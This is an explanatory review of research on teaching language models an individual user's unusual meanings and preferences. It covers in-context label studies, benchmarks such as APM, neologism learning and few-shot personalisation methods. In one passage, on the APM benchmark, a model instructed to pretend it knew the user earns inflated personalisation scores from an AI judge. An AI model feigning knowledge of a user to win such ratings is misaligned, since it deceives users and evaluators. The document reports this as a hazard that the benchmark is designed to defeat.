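People are more likely to slip on some cases than on others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, participants picked their usual patient at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the choice, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time when opinion was divided. People were also less stable on choices they found difficult. On Ana's diagnostic cases, she departs from common usage, so she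 may be less consistent on them than on the rest of her mail. She may also be sure of her unusual view, and we would have to retest her on those cases to find out.

Diagnostic cases should also be retested because slips can create false ones. Suppose Ana's settled view matches the default on 84 of 100 messages and she slips on 5 percent. About 4 of those 84 will get the wrong label and look like diagnostic cases, while about 1 of the 16 real ones will be missed. That leaves 19 apparent diagnostic cases, of which 4 are mistakes. A model that matched her settled view perfectly would seem to fail on those 4, even though her overall retest agreement would be a respectable 90 percent. The simplest remedy is to count a message as diagnostic only if she disagrees with the default both times.

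### A benchmark with random preferences

A model could also guess Ana's preferences correctly from a stereotype. If her own emails are curt, it might guess that she dislikes long ones and be right without having learned anything from her labels. *APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) introduces a benchmark that makes such guesses useless. It tests whether a system can adapt its writing style to a user who never states a preference.

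Each simulated user has one or two of ten attributes, such as "enthusiastic" or "anxious". A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in that user's manner, and a system has to work out from these prompts what the user likes. Responses can have ten traits, such as "persuasive" or "casual". A hidden table, which the researchers redraw at random for each run, links attributes to traits. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run, but in another they might want responses that avoid persuasion, or care only about how casual the response is. Common beliefs about enthusiastic people therefore don't help the system.

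In the notation of the benchmark, a user's attributes form a list of numbers **a**, in which 1 means that the user has an attribute, −1 that the user has its opposite and 0 that it plays no role. The random table is a matrix C, and the user's preferences are **p** = C**a**. A judge, which is another language model, gives the response y a score J_j(y) for each trait j. The reward is the sum of these scores weighted by the user's preferences:

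reward = Σ_j p_j J_j(y).

Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero, however biased the judge is. The expected reward is the sum over all traits j and attributes i of E[C_ji a_i J_j(y)]. The researchers draw the table C independently of the users and the prompts, and the output of a system that ignores the history can't depend on C, so each term splits into E[C_ji] × E[a_i J_j(y)]. The entries of C are positive or negative with equal probability, so E[C_ji] is zero and so is every term. For example, a judge that overrates persuasive writing adds to the reward in half of the runs and subtracts just as much in the other half. Similarly, in the example of Ana and Ben, a model that ignores the examples can't gain on one person without losing on the other.

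The precaution is necessary because judges easily mistake a pretence of knowing the user for personalisation. The researchers told a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. When a judge that also had no information about the user rated how personalised the responses were, the average score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. The same judge rated the responses as worse overall. When the judge had a description of a user to compare the responses with, the pretence still more than doubled the score. When the preferred direction of each trait was reversed at random, as it is in the benchmark, scores stayed close to the midpoint of the scale.

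Spohn and colleagues compared several ways to personalise responses. "Retrieval" finds the three most similar users in a training set and puts their preferred responses, or summaries of their preferences, into the prompt. "Prompt optimisation" turns the user's history into a learned input for the model. "Routing" trains a small classifier to predict the one trait that matters most to the user, then gives the model a plain instruction such as "be persuasive". The table shows the number of users who got a better response than an unpersonalised model would give, divided by the number who got a worse one.

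| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval, with example responses | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | not tested |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing, told the user's true main preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

Routing was clearly the best method. On the larger model, it won about 64 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. A version given the user's true main preference won about 74 percent, so even the correct preference often made no visible improvement. Personalising the larger model through routing also lowered its accuracy on a test of age bias from about 93 to 79 percent.

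The benchmark removes stereotypes, but it doesn't isolate what a system learns from one person. The test users never label or rate anything. Their prompts reveal which attributes they have, and the system has to learn what such people like from the ratings of 4,000 other simulated users. With only 500 of those users, routing's ratio on the larger model fell from 1.79 to 1.23. More prompts from the test user also raised the ratio, from 1.52 with one prompt to 2.21 with four. In Ana's case, a system would learn from thousands of strangers that people who write the way she does object to long emails. With only her ten labels, it would have to learn that objection from the labels themselves.

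### Is there such a thing as the person's share?

It would be convenient to say that, for example, 30 percent of a model's answer came from Ana and 70 percent from its prior. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this in general. It multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each label, so the contributions add up only after taking logarithms:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios.

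The model in the earlier example assumes that one label in ten is a mistake, and its prior makes the default reading a million times as likely as Ana's concept. The prior contributes −6 to the base-10 log odds of Ana's concept over the default reading, and each diagnostic label adds 0.95.

| Diagnostic labels seen | Log odds for Ana's concept | Probability of Ana's concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6.00 | 0.0001% |
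| 5 | −1.23 | 6% |
| 6 | −0.27 | 35% |
| 7 | +0.68 | 83% |
| 8 | +1.63 | 98% |

All eight labels are equally strong evidence, but the seventh raises the probability by 48 percentage points and the first by less than a thousandth of a point. If we measured Ana's share by changes in probability, it would depend mostly on how close the model already was to changing its answer. Her first six labels would seem to have had no effect if we counted only yes/no answers.

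Even the logarithms don't give a meaningful percentage when the prior and the evidence from the labels have opposite signs. After seven labels, Ana's evidence comes to +6.68 and the prior to −6, for a total of +0.68, so her "share" would be about 980 percent. Reporting where the model started and how far it moved makes more sense. If a model gives probabilities for its answers, researchers can compare the log odds of each answer before and after the examples. This would show movement on the 14 diagnostic cases that the model still gets wrong. Real models may not add up evidence as neatly as the formula does.

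A share can be well defined if it describes variation across many answers. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, split the variance in a model's responses into a part due to what users want, a part due to how they phrase it and a remainder. By "intent" they mean what a prompt asks for, which is different from one person's concept. A researcher could adapt the method by putting many people's examples into the prompt in turn and measuring how much of the variation in the model's labels depends on whose examples they are.

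The share would depend on who those people were. If they all used "rude" in much the same way, it would be small even for a model that learned perfectly from each of them, and the same model would get a larger share if they differed as much as Ana and Ben. Variance also measures only how much the answers change, so a model that consistently misread each person's examples in a different way could still get a high share.

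## What happens when the examples contradict the usual meaning of a word?

On a diagnostic case, Ana's labels and the ordinary meaning of "rude" support different answers. Researchers have tested conflicts like this since at least 2022 by putting wrongly labelled examples into a prompt and checking whether the model follows them. In the earliest results, the labels hardly seemed to matter.

### Random labels and flipped labels

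Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in a prompt with random ones. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks. Even when every label was wrong, the models did better than with no examples.

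The examples helped in other ways. With standard prompting, scores fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the real labels. In most set-ups, they also fell when the example texts came from an unrelated source. Of the six models, the one with extra training in learning from prompts was least affected by which label went with which text.

Random labels are a poor imitation of Ana's, though, because they contradict one another as well as the usual meaning. They contain no pattern to learn, so ignoring them is sensible. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used consistently wrong labels. They flipped every label in six tasks with two possible labels, so that, for example, positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They then scored the models against the true labels, so a model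 that followed the flipped examples would score well below 50 percent.

When the labels in the examples were flipped, small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so more than three quarters of its answers followed the flipped labels. Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31 percent, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

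Flipping is still easier to learn than Ana's concept. The model can judge reviews as before and swap the two words at the end. If it swapped its answers for Ana's email, it would get every diagnostic case right but every other case wrong, including "Got it, thanks".

### Recognising a task and learning one

Researchers often explain these results by distinguishing task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples identify a task the model can already do. A few reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify sentiment classification, even if the labels are wrong. In task learning, the model learns from the examples how the texts relate to the labels. In Bayesian terms, recognition selects a concept with a high prior, while learning can reach one with a low prior.

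Models partly recognize the task and partly learn from how the examples are paired with labels. Later studies found that random labels hurt performance much more when the prompt contains more of them, which wouldn't happen if models ignored the pairings. But recognition alone can produce high scores on ordinary tasks, and it isn't enough for a model to learn Ana's concept. The model would recognize that she wants her email sorted by rudeness, then apply the usual meaning of the word.

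### How hard the prior pulls

In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a model's answers follow its prior when the examples in the prompt have correct labels. They chose emotion recognition because people can reasonably disagree about which emotions a text expresses. One dataset had 886 tweets and 11 emotions. The other had 800 Reddit comments and 27 emotions, which they merged into seven groups. A text could have several labels or none.

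Each model sorted the texts with correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and then again with labels drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. The second set of answers served as an estimate of the prior, because random labels allow recognition but leave nothing to learn. The researchers then checked whether the first set of answers was closer to the second set or to the true labels. One of their measures was the Jaccard score, which divides the number of labels that two answers share by the number that appear in either of them:

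J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose the true labels for a tweet are "joy" and "surprise". With correctly labeled examples in its prompt, the model answers "joy" and "optimism". With randomly labeled examples, it answers "joy", "optimism" and "love", which is taken as its prior. The first answer scores 1/3 against the true labels and 2/3 against the prior. The pull of the prior is the difference between the two scores, 1/3.

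The test covered five models, with 5, 15 or 25 examples in the prompt. Most models' predictions were closer to their priors than to the true labels, and this bias tended to grow with model size. It was stronger in the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) than in the version with 13 billion, and very strong in GPT-3.5. Only the smaller models' predictions were ever closer to the true labels. Adding examples did not generally weaken the bias, and GPT-3.5 scored about the same with correct labels as with random ones.

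A further test used the model's own earlier answers as the labels in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored nearly twice as high against those labels as it usually did against the true ones. It could apply a complicated set of labels quite consistently if they matched the answers it already tended to give.

Part of the measured pull may come from noise in the data, which limits how well a model can match the annotators' labels but not how well it can match its own answers. But a much smaller model trained directly on these datasets beat all the language models, by more than 50 percent on the Reddit comments, so the labels contained patterns that the prompts did not convey.

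The effect of size is less certain, because GPT-3.5 differs from the smallest models in training as well as size, and Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning alone strengthens the prior. The two versions of Llama 2 allow a better comparison, but they are only two models.

Wei and colleagues had also found that larger models were better at following flipped labels, which looks like the opposite result. The results probably differ because the examples in the two tests carry different amounts of information. Every flipped label contradicts the default reading in the same simple way. The emotion labels often partly agree with the default, and where they differ from it they follow no single rule. Ana's case is in between, since her rule is simple but only some of her labels distinguish it from the default.

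### Reasoning and pooled labels

A model that works through each case before answering might depend less on its first impression. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* by adding expert-written reasoning to each example, explaining why its label applied. They used Reddit comments, some labelled for emotions and others for moral themes such as care, loyalty and authority. The reasoning helped the smallest model considerably on emotions and made little difference to the larger ones. The larger models' answers were still less similar to the true labels than to the answers they gave when the examples had random labels and random reasoning.

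Their explanations gave little sign of this. Human reviewers judged 99 percent of GPT-4o mini's reasoning about moral themes relevant and plausible when the examples were correct, and 81 percent when the examples had random labels and reasoning. A model's sensible explanation of why a message was rude would therefore be weak evidence that it had learned Ana's concept.

The labels in these tests also pooled the opinions of several annotators. Different annotators' views may prevail on different comments, so pooled labels may not follow any consistent concept. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) compared pooled labels with those of 11 individual annotators. Models given 45 examples usually matched the individuals' labels better than they matched the pooled ones. They also tended to do better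 with annotators who departed from the majority, although most of those correlations were not statistically significant.

One annotator used "authority" in a consistent but unusual way, much as Ana uses "rude". This person applied the label more readily than the others, even to comments that mentioned just one authority figure. In 11 of 12 tests, the models scored higher on this label with the annotator's real labels than with random ones. GPT-4o mini's score, for example, rose from 0.23 with random labels to 0.40 with real ones, where 1 is perfect.

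That was the highest score any model reached on the label, so the models had only partly learned how the annotator used it. The evaluation set had only 100 comments, and the label may have been easier to learn because the annotator used it often. A large gap also remained between the language models and the small model trained directly on the data, so pooling explains only some of the pull. Chochlakis and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4o mini in any of their three papers, and current models, which can reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

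### Redefining a word outright

Ana could also tell the model what she means by "rude". In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, much stranger definitions. For example, they told it to interpret "letter" as "mouse". They combined 30 common words into 870 ordered pairs and measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." with each word in a pair.

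Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 percent and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent. Without the instruction, an example of the new usage, such as "The letter eats crumbs", barely increased the model's probability of calling a mouse a letter, and it raised the probability of "mouse" by about 5 percentage points.

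The researchers then placed one sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be completed. The added sentence's effect depended on how it used the two words. The table shows the pattern for the instruction that "letter" means "mouse", with shortened example sentences.

| Sentence after the instruction | How it uses the words | Effect on the model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The letter eats crumbs." | As instructed | Little change |
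| "She mailed the mouse." | With the opposite swap | Reverses to "mouse" |
| "The mouse eats crumbs." | "Mouse" in its ordinary sense | Reverses to "mouse" |
| "She mailed the letter." | "Letter" in its ordinary sense | Weaker preference for "letter", but no reversal |

One contrary sentence could therefore undo an explicit instruction, even though nothing in the prompt linked the two. Ana's email may contain such sentences. If she defines "rude" as wasting the reader's time, and one of the messages in the prompt includes "Sorry I was rude yesterday, I shouldn't have sworn", that ordinary use of the word might weaken her definition.

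Four other versions of the instruction produced a similar pattern on a smaller set of pairs, so the reversal did not depend on the exact wording. But the study covers only one model, which had to answer without reasoning first. It also measures which word the model produces, and a model might understand a redefinition without adopting it in its own sentences.

### How many examples it takes

A single example of a new usage may have almost no effect, but the evidence from many examples can add up. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for how fast this happens. They start from the log-odds form of Bayes' rule and compare two concepts, the one being taught (c) and the one the model favours at first (c′). The log prior odds of c over c′, b, are therefore negative, and the examples add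 evidence to them. They assume that each label a concept gets wrong lowers that concept's log likelihood by a fixed amount. If all N labels fit c and contradict c′, the evidence grows in proportion to N.

Real models learn more slowly than this. Earlier measurements had shown that a model's error in predicting the nth example in a prompt falls towards a floor, and that the part above the floor shrinks roughly as A·n^(−α), where A and α are constants. Adding up that part over all N examples gives approximately

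∫₀ᴺ A n^(−α) dn = [A / (1 − α)] N^(1 − α).

Bigelow and colleagues use this slower growth in place of the straight line. Writing γ for A / (1 − α), they get

log posterior odds = b + γ N^(1 − α).

When α is zero, every example counts equally and γ is the weight of evidence from each one. As α rises towards 1, later examples add less. The discount is an empirical adjustment, because nothing in Bayes' rule makes the fiftieth independent label weaker evidence than the first.

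The taught concept overtakes the alternative when the log posterior odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α)).

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the person's concept, so b = ln(1/1,000) = −6.91, and γ is 0.7. For an ideal learner with α = 0, each example roughly doubles the odds, so ten examples are enough to overcome the prior, because 2^10 is just over 1,000. With α = 0.5, the square root of N must reach 6.91/0.7 = 9.87, which takes 98 examples.

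| Examples, all contradicting the alternative | Probability of the person's concept, α = 0 | Probability of the person's concept, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 52% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 98 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Someone who stopped after 20 examples in the last column would probably conclude that the model couldn't learn the concept, even though its log odds would already be almost halfway to the switching point.

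The discount matters most when the usual meaning is deeply entrenched. In the earlier example, Ana needed seven diagnostic labels to overcome prior odds of a million to one. With the same γ but α = 0.5, she would need 40, and she has labelled only ten messages. These values of α and γ are illustrative, and both vary between models and tasks.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on open models with up to 128 examples in the prompt. In some tests, the examples answered yes/no questions as a particular character would, such as someone interested in science or music. In another, the model labelled sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples that consistently swapped the three labels. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's behaviour for a group of mostly harmless characters, and 0.96 for the swapped labels.

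The swapped labels took many more examples to learn than the characters did. This makes sense if the prior matters as the formula implies. A model can easily answer as a music lover would, but its training text almost never uses "positive" to mean "neutral".

The researchers also changed the models' internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering, which acted like a change in the prior. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and tested it at others, using the same numbers of examples throughout. The high correlations therefore don't show that someone could see how a model responds to its first ten examples and predict how many more it would need. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts, so a particular set of ten examples could do much better or worse.

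In these experiments, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 began to match the characters after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller models did. Together with the flipped-label results, this suggests that larger models can abandon a default quickly when every example supports the same familiar alternative.

Ordinary text is less uniform than these examples. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the emotions in a story after each sentence. They note that the strength of the evidence varies enormously from one text to another, which makes a simple learning curve hard to apply. Ana's messages also vary in strength. The slide 4 message is strong evidence against the default reading, while "Got it, thanks" is almost no evidence.

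Models may also fail to update when they have to weigh several considerations at once. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2 9B could recommend flights to a simulated user after seeing which ones the user had chosen before. Without special training, it picked the ideal Bayesian recommendation about a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three flights. An instruction-tuned Gemma-2 of the same size had followed the learning curve closely in the experiments with characters, so choosing between two familiar patterns of answers is apparently much easier than working out how much someone cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

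### Using a new word instead

Ana could avoid the old meaning of "rude" by inventing a word and labelling her messages "zib" or "not zib". Wei and colleagues similarly replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. In a hate speech task with eight examples of each kind, two earlier OpenAI models were close to chance, but the largest of the series scored above 80 percent.

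Using the invented word discards the prior for "rude", which is often helpful. In the example with 100 messages, the default reading was right on 80. If Ana switched to "zib", the model would have to learn from her ten labels how to sort those 80 as well as the 20 diagnostic cases. It would not even have the hint that the labels have something to do with manners.

A more thorough method, neologism learning, adds the new word to the model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only the numbers for those words. The rest of the model stayed as it was. The training prompts asked for an answer of the new kind, followed by an answer with the intended quality, such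 as being one sentence long or flattering the user. The researchers measured how much of the distance to the training answers each word covered:

gap closed = (score with the new word − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score).

Across seven qualities, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap on average, although the word for long answers closed only 36 percent. Each word took 2,100 training examples. When the prompt instead contained ten examples of a quality, Gemma did far worse than it had with trained words, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, did quite well.

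Examples in the prompt can still work better than a trained word for a familiar quality. In another test, five examples in the prompt made 92 percent of answers short, compared with 74 percent for a trained word. The trained word worked better when the goal was an answer to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer, a quality with no ordinary name. It succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the prompt. This fits the distinction between recognition and learning, since a model can recognise a request for short answers but probably has no existing concept for answers to which another model assigns a high probability.

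Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what a new word meant to it. They checked its descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word, which closed 83 percent of the gap on average. Ana could check any word she taught the same way.

Some of the synonyms the model offered were odd, such as "lack" for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An English speaker would be unlikely to guess this, so even a model's default reading of an ordinary word can differ from common usage.

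A trained word may add little if a plain description is available. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. For short answers, the trained word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and ordinary instructions closed 94.8 percent. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the figures were 69.2 and 85.7 percent. Fine-tuning on the same data did worse than either method, partly because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and the researchers had not searched for better settings. Both neologism studies taught a way of answering and used a thousand or more training examples, so they don't show whether ten labels could teach a model to sort email by an invented word.

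## How well do models learn what one particular person means?

Teaching a model one person's concept is worthwhile only if people differ enough that an average serves them badly. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one, give a rough measure of how much people differ. The site pools everyone's votes into a single ranking. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's own ranking and the pooled one was 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

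That figure almost certainly exaggerates how much people differ. It comes from the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates the model strengths that best explain all of a user's votes at once. Elo ratings, which are updated after each vote, gave an average correlation of 0.43. Both methods used the same votes from the same users, so differences in taste can't explain the gap. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. But it is also unreliable when there are few votes. If a model has won every comparison in a user's record, no finite strength fits best, and the estimate becomes extreme.

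The users asked 59 different questions on average, so each of the 20 models appeared in about six comparisons per user. A model with a 60 percent chance of winning each comparison, whoever the user, would still win three or fewer out of six 46 percent of the time, and many users would therefore seem to rate it no better than average.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of σ, and a user's votes measure each strength with a typical error of s, someone who agreed perfectly with the pooled ranking would show a correlation of about

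σ / √(σ² + s²).

If σ is 0.7 in log odds, a model one standard deviation above average beats an average model two thirds of the time. With six comparisons, s is at least 0.82 and the correlation is about 0.65. For a user with only 25 votes, the correlation is about 0.48. On these assumptions, noise explains much of the gap between 0.43 and 1. It doesn't explain a figure as low as 0.04, which probably has more to do with fitting Bradley-Terry to so few votes.

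Some of the differences between users are probably real. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a network to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and style of the user's questions. Its error was lower than that of a guess based on the average user, by 35 percent for Elo ratings and 12 percent for Bradley-Terry ratings. If the differences were pure noise, they would not be predictable. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the network's design by its results on the same users. A programmer and a novelist may also prefer different models because they ask for different things, even if they judge answers by the same standard. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves would show how much of the variation is noise.

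### People who disagree with others are harder to predict

The largest study of predicting individual judgments is *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* by Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026). They collected 46 datasets in which people had rated English texts for qualities such as politeness, emotion and hatefulness. They hid about 5 percent of the ratings in each dataset and had 15 algorithms predict them. Some algorithms took averages, some worked like film recommendation systems, and some processed the text with an early language model such as BERT or GPT-2 and learned a separate output for each rater.

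The researchers then asked which raters the algorithms predicted badly, using a regression:

error = α + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × log(number of hidden ratings).

A rater's disagreement score is the share of other raters who gave a different rating to the same text, averaged over texts. Sparsity is the share of texts that the rater didn't rate. The term α gives each algorithm its own average error on each dataset, so the regression compares raters only with others who rated the same dataset.

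Predictions were clearly worse when disagreement was higher. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error, as a fraction of the squared rating range, was higher by 0.025 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For yes/no ratings and yes/no predictions, that is 2.5 more mistakes in every hundred. The effect is modest, but it held when the researchers resampled the groups of related datasets 10,000 times and when they left out each family of algorithms in turn.

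The amount of data from each person made no significant difference. The coefficient for sparsity was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003. Ana might still gain from labelling more messages, because the study compared people who happened to rate many texts with people who rated few. It did not vary how many ratings an algorithm got from the same person. The control for hidden ratings may also conceal part of the benefit. The hidden ratings are a small sample of all the ratings, so people who gave more training data usually have more hidden ratings too, and γ could absorb some of the effect of the extra data.

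Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret the first result as a bias towards people with popular opinions. But some people who disagree with the majority may just be careless. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistency, misunderstanding of the task and low-effort work among the causes of disagreement, as well as real differences of perspective.

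Suppose Ana disagrees with the majority on 30 percent of texts, always for the same reason. Carl answers at random on 60 percent of texts and follows the majority on the rest, so he also disagrees with it on 30 percent. An algorithm that predicts the majority's answer will be wrong about each of them 30 percent of the time, and the regression will treat them alike.

| | Ana | Carl |
| --- | --- | --- |
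| Disagrees with the majority | 30% | 30% |
| Errors if the algorithm predicts the majority | 30% | 30% |
| Errors of the best possible algorithm | 0% | 30% |
| Gives the same label when asked again | 100% | 70% |

Only Ana has grounds for complaint, because a better algorithm could learn her view. Asking both of them to label the texts again would tell them apart. So would checking whether extra labels improve predictions, which they should for Ana but not for Carl. The regression can't show this because it has no term combining disagreement with the amount of data. The researchers relied on the datasets' creators to screen out invalid ratings. Both explanations are probably partly true, so the 0.025 is best read as an upper limit on the harm to people with settled but unusual views, at least for these algorithms.

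The study didn't prompt any language models to predict ratings because, in preliminary trials, doing so had cost too much and worked no better than the other methods. The result may therefore not apply to a model with Ana's labels in its prompt. The models that Chochlakis and colleagues prompted tended to do better with annotators who disagreed with the majority, though the evidence wasn't conclusive.

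### Learning from many users how to adapt to one

A language model can also practise adapting to people before it meets Ana. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, call their version few-shot preference optimisation. The training repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick one user from a large training set.
2. Put a few of that user's choices into the prompt, each consisting of a question, the answer the user preferred and the answer the user rejected.
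3. Add a new question, and adjust the model's weights to make the answer this user would prefer more likely, and the other one less likely.
4. Move on to another user, whose preferences may be the opposite.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E_user [ loss_θ (held-out choice | N choices by the same user) ].

The same held-out answer can be right for one user and wrong for another, so the model can reduce its loss by using the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new person's choices go into the prompt, as in ordinary in-context learning.

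This takes far more data than researchers could easily collect from people, so Singh and colleagues generated over a million preferences from simulated users. Their broadest test of three used 1,500 invented people, each with an age, a gender, a region and a written description. These people asked everyday questions about topics such as travel and hobbies, and GPT-4o chose answers on their behalf. Where a description left a choice open, GPT-4o picked an answer and added a sentence to the description to keep later choices consistent.

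They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. When the trained model had eight of the simulated user's examples in its prompt, a judge given the user's description preferred its answers to the untrained model's 82.6 percent of the time. With the examples in its own prompt, the untrained model reached 63.2 percent. A baseline listed only as IPO, the name of the preference-training objective, reached 72.4 percent. If that baseline ignored the user's examples, as its name suggests, training on preferences in general accounts for about two thirds of the trained model's gain over 50 percent.

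Fifty real people then made a set of choices and compared answers to 11 further questions. They preferred the personalised answer to the untrained model's 68 percent of the time, and to one from a model fine-tuned on varied answers without personalisation 72 percent of the time. The method transfers from simulated users to real ones, at least for questions about recommendations, which the researchers chose because they are mostly harmless. The human study didn't include the IPO baseline or show participants answers based on someone else's choices, which would have tested how much of the 68 percent was due to personalisation, so that remains unclear.

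### Learning from one person alone

DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues introduced in *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), trains a model on one person's work. Someone who wants a model to write emails their way supplies fewer than ten emails as demonstrations. DITTO first trains the model directly on these. The model then writes its own emails for the same prompts, and DITTO treats each of the person's emails as better than anything the model wrote. Further training on these comparisons moves the model towards the demonstrations. The cycle repeats with new emails from the updated model.

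Seven demonstrations, with ten attempts by the model at each, give 70 comparison pairs without any more effort from the person. The pairs show the model which of its own habits to drop, but they contain no new information about what the person wants. In tests on news articles, emails and blog posts, and in a study with 16 participants, DITTO's win rates averaged 19 percentage points higher than those of few-shot prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and related methods.

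DITTO is better suited to learning from Ana's writing than from her labels. A 100-word email shows many of her choices about tone, length and layout, while a label provides only one bit of information. If she used DITTO to train a model on ten labels, the only "worse" attempt it could compare with each label would be the opposite label.

*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) also measured a drawback of training on one person, using 50 famous people as test cases. GPT-4 simulated each person's choices between answers, and human annotators agreed with those choices 78 percent of the time. Half the questions were tailored to the individual, and half were on subjects such as politics or diet where the 50 disagree. A separate model trained on 100 of one person's simulated choices predicted that person's other choices well. On the divisive questions, this training did not help the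 model predict anyone else's choices, so training would have to start over for each new user.

### Describing the person first

Several methods turn a person's examples into a written description and then predict from the description. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, calls these descriptions value profiles. One model reads a person's ratings and writes down values that could explain them. Another model uses the profile in place of the ratings to predict new judgments. For Ana, the profile might read "respects the reader's time and doesn't mind strong language". She could check and correct that description, which she couldn't do with a list of numbers inside a network.

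The profiles kept more than 70 percent of the predictive information in the ratings they were based on. Sorensen also grouped people by their profiles, and these groups predicted ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups, so knowing what someone values is evidently more useful than knowing their age or gender. The 70 percent figure is an average, though, and doesn't show whose information was lost. A habit seems most likely to be left out if it is hard to put into words or if the model writing the profile treats it as implausible.

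Tang and colleagues tested the same idea on their famous people. Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, read four of a person's choices and wrote two paragraphs about that person's background and preferences. These descriptions were mostly generic. Their word overlap with a high-quality description was 0.23 for the right person and 0.22 for a random one. GPT-4's descriptions did a little better, at 0.29 and 0.26.

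Even these slightly informative descriptions helped once a model had been trained to use them. The researchers trained one model on many people's choices, with GPT-4's description of each person in the prompt, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. It won 63 percent of its comparisons with the alternatives, judged by GPT-4 in the role of each person. The original Zephyr, which lacked this training, won 48 percent with no description and 42 percent with one.

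Singh and colleagues combined a description with few-shot preference optimisation. Their model first wrote a description of the user from eight of that user's choices, then answered. This raised its win rate on simulated users from 82.6 to 90.3 percent, close to the 90.9 percent that the untrained model reached when given the true description. The gap is small partly because a written description determined every choice the simulated users made, which no paragraph does for a real person.

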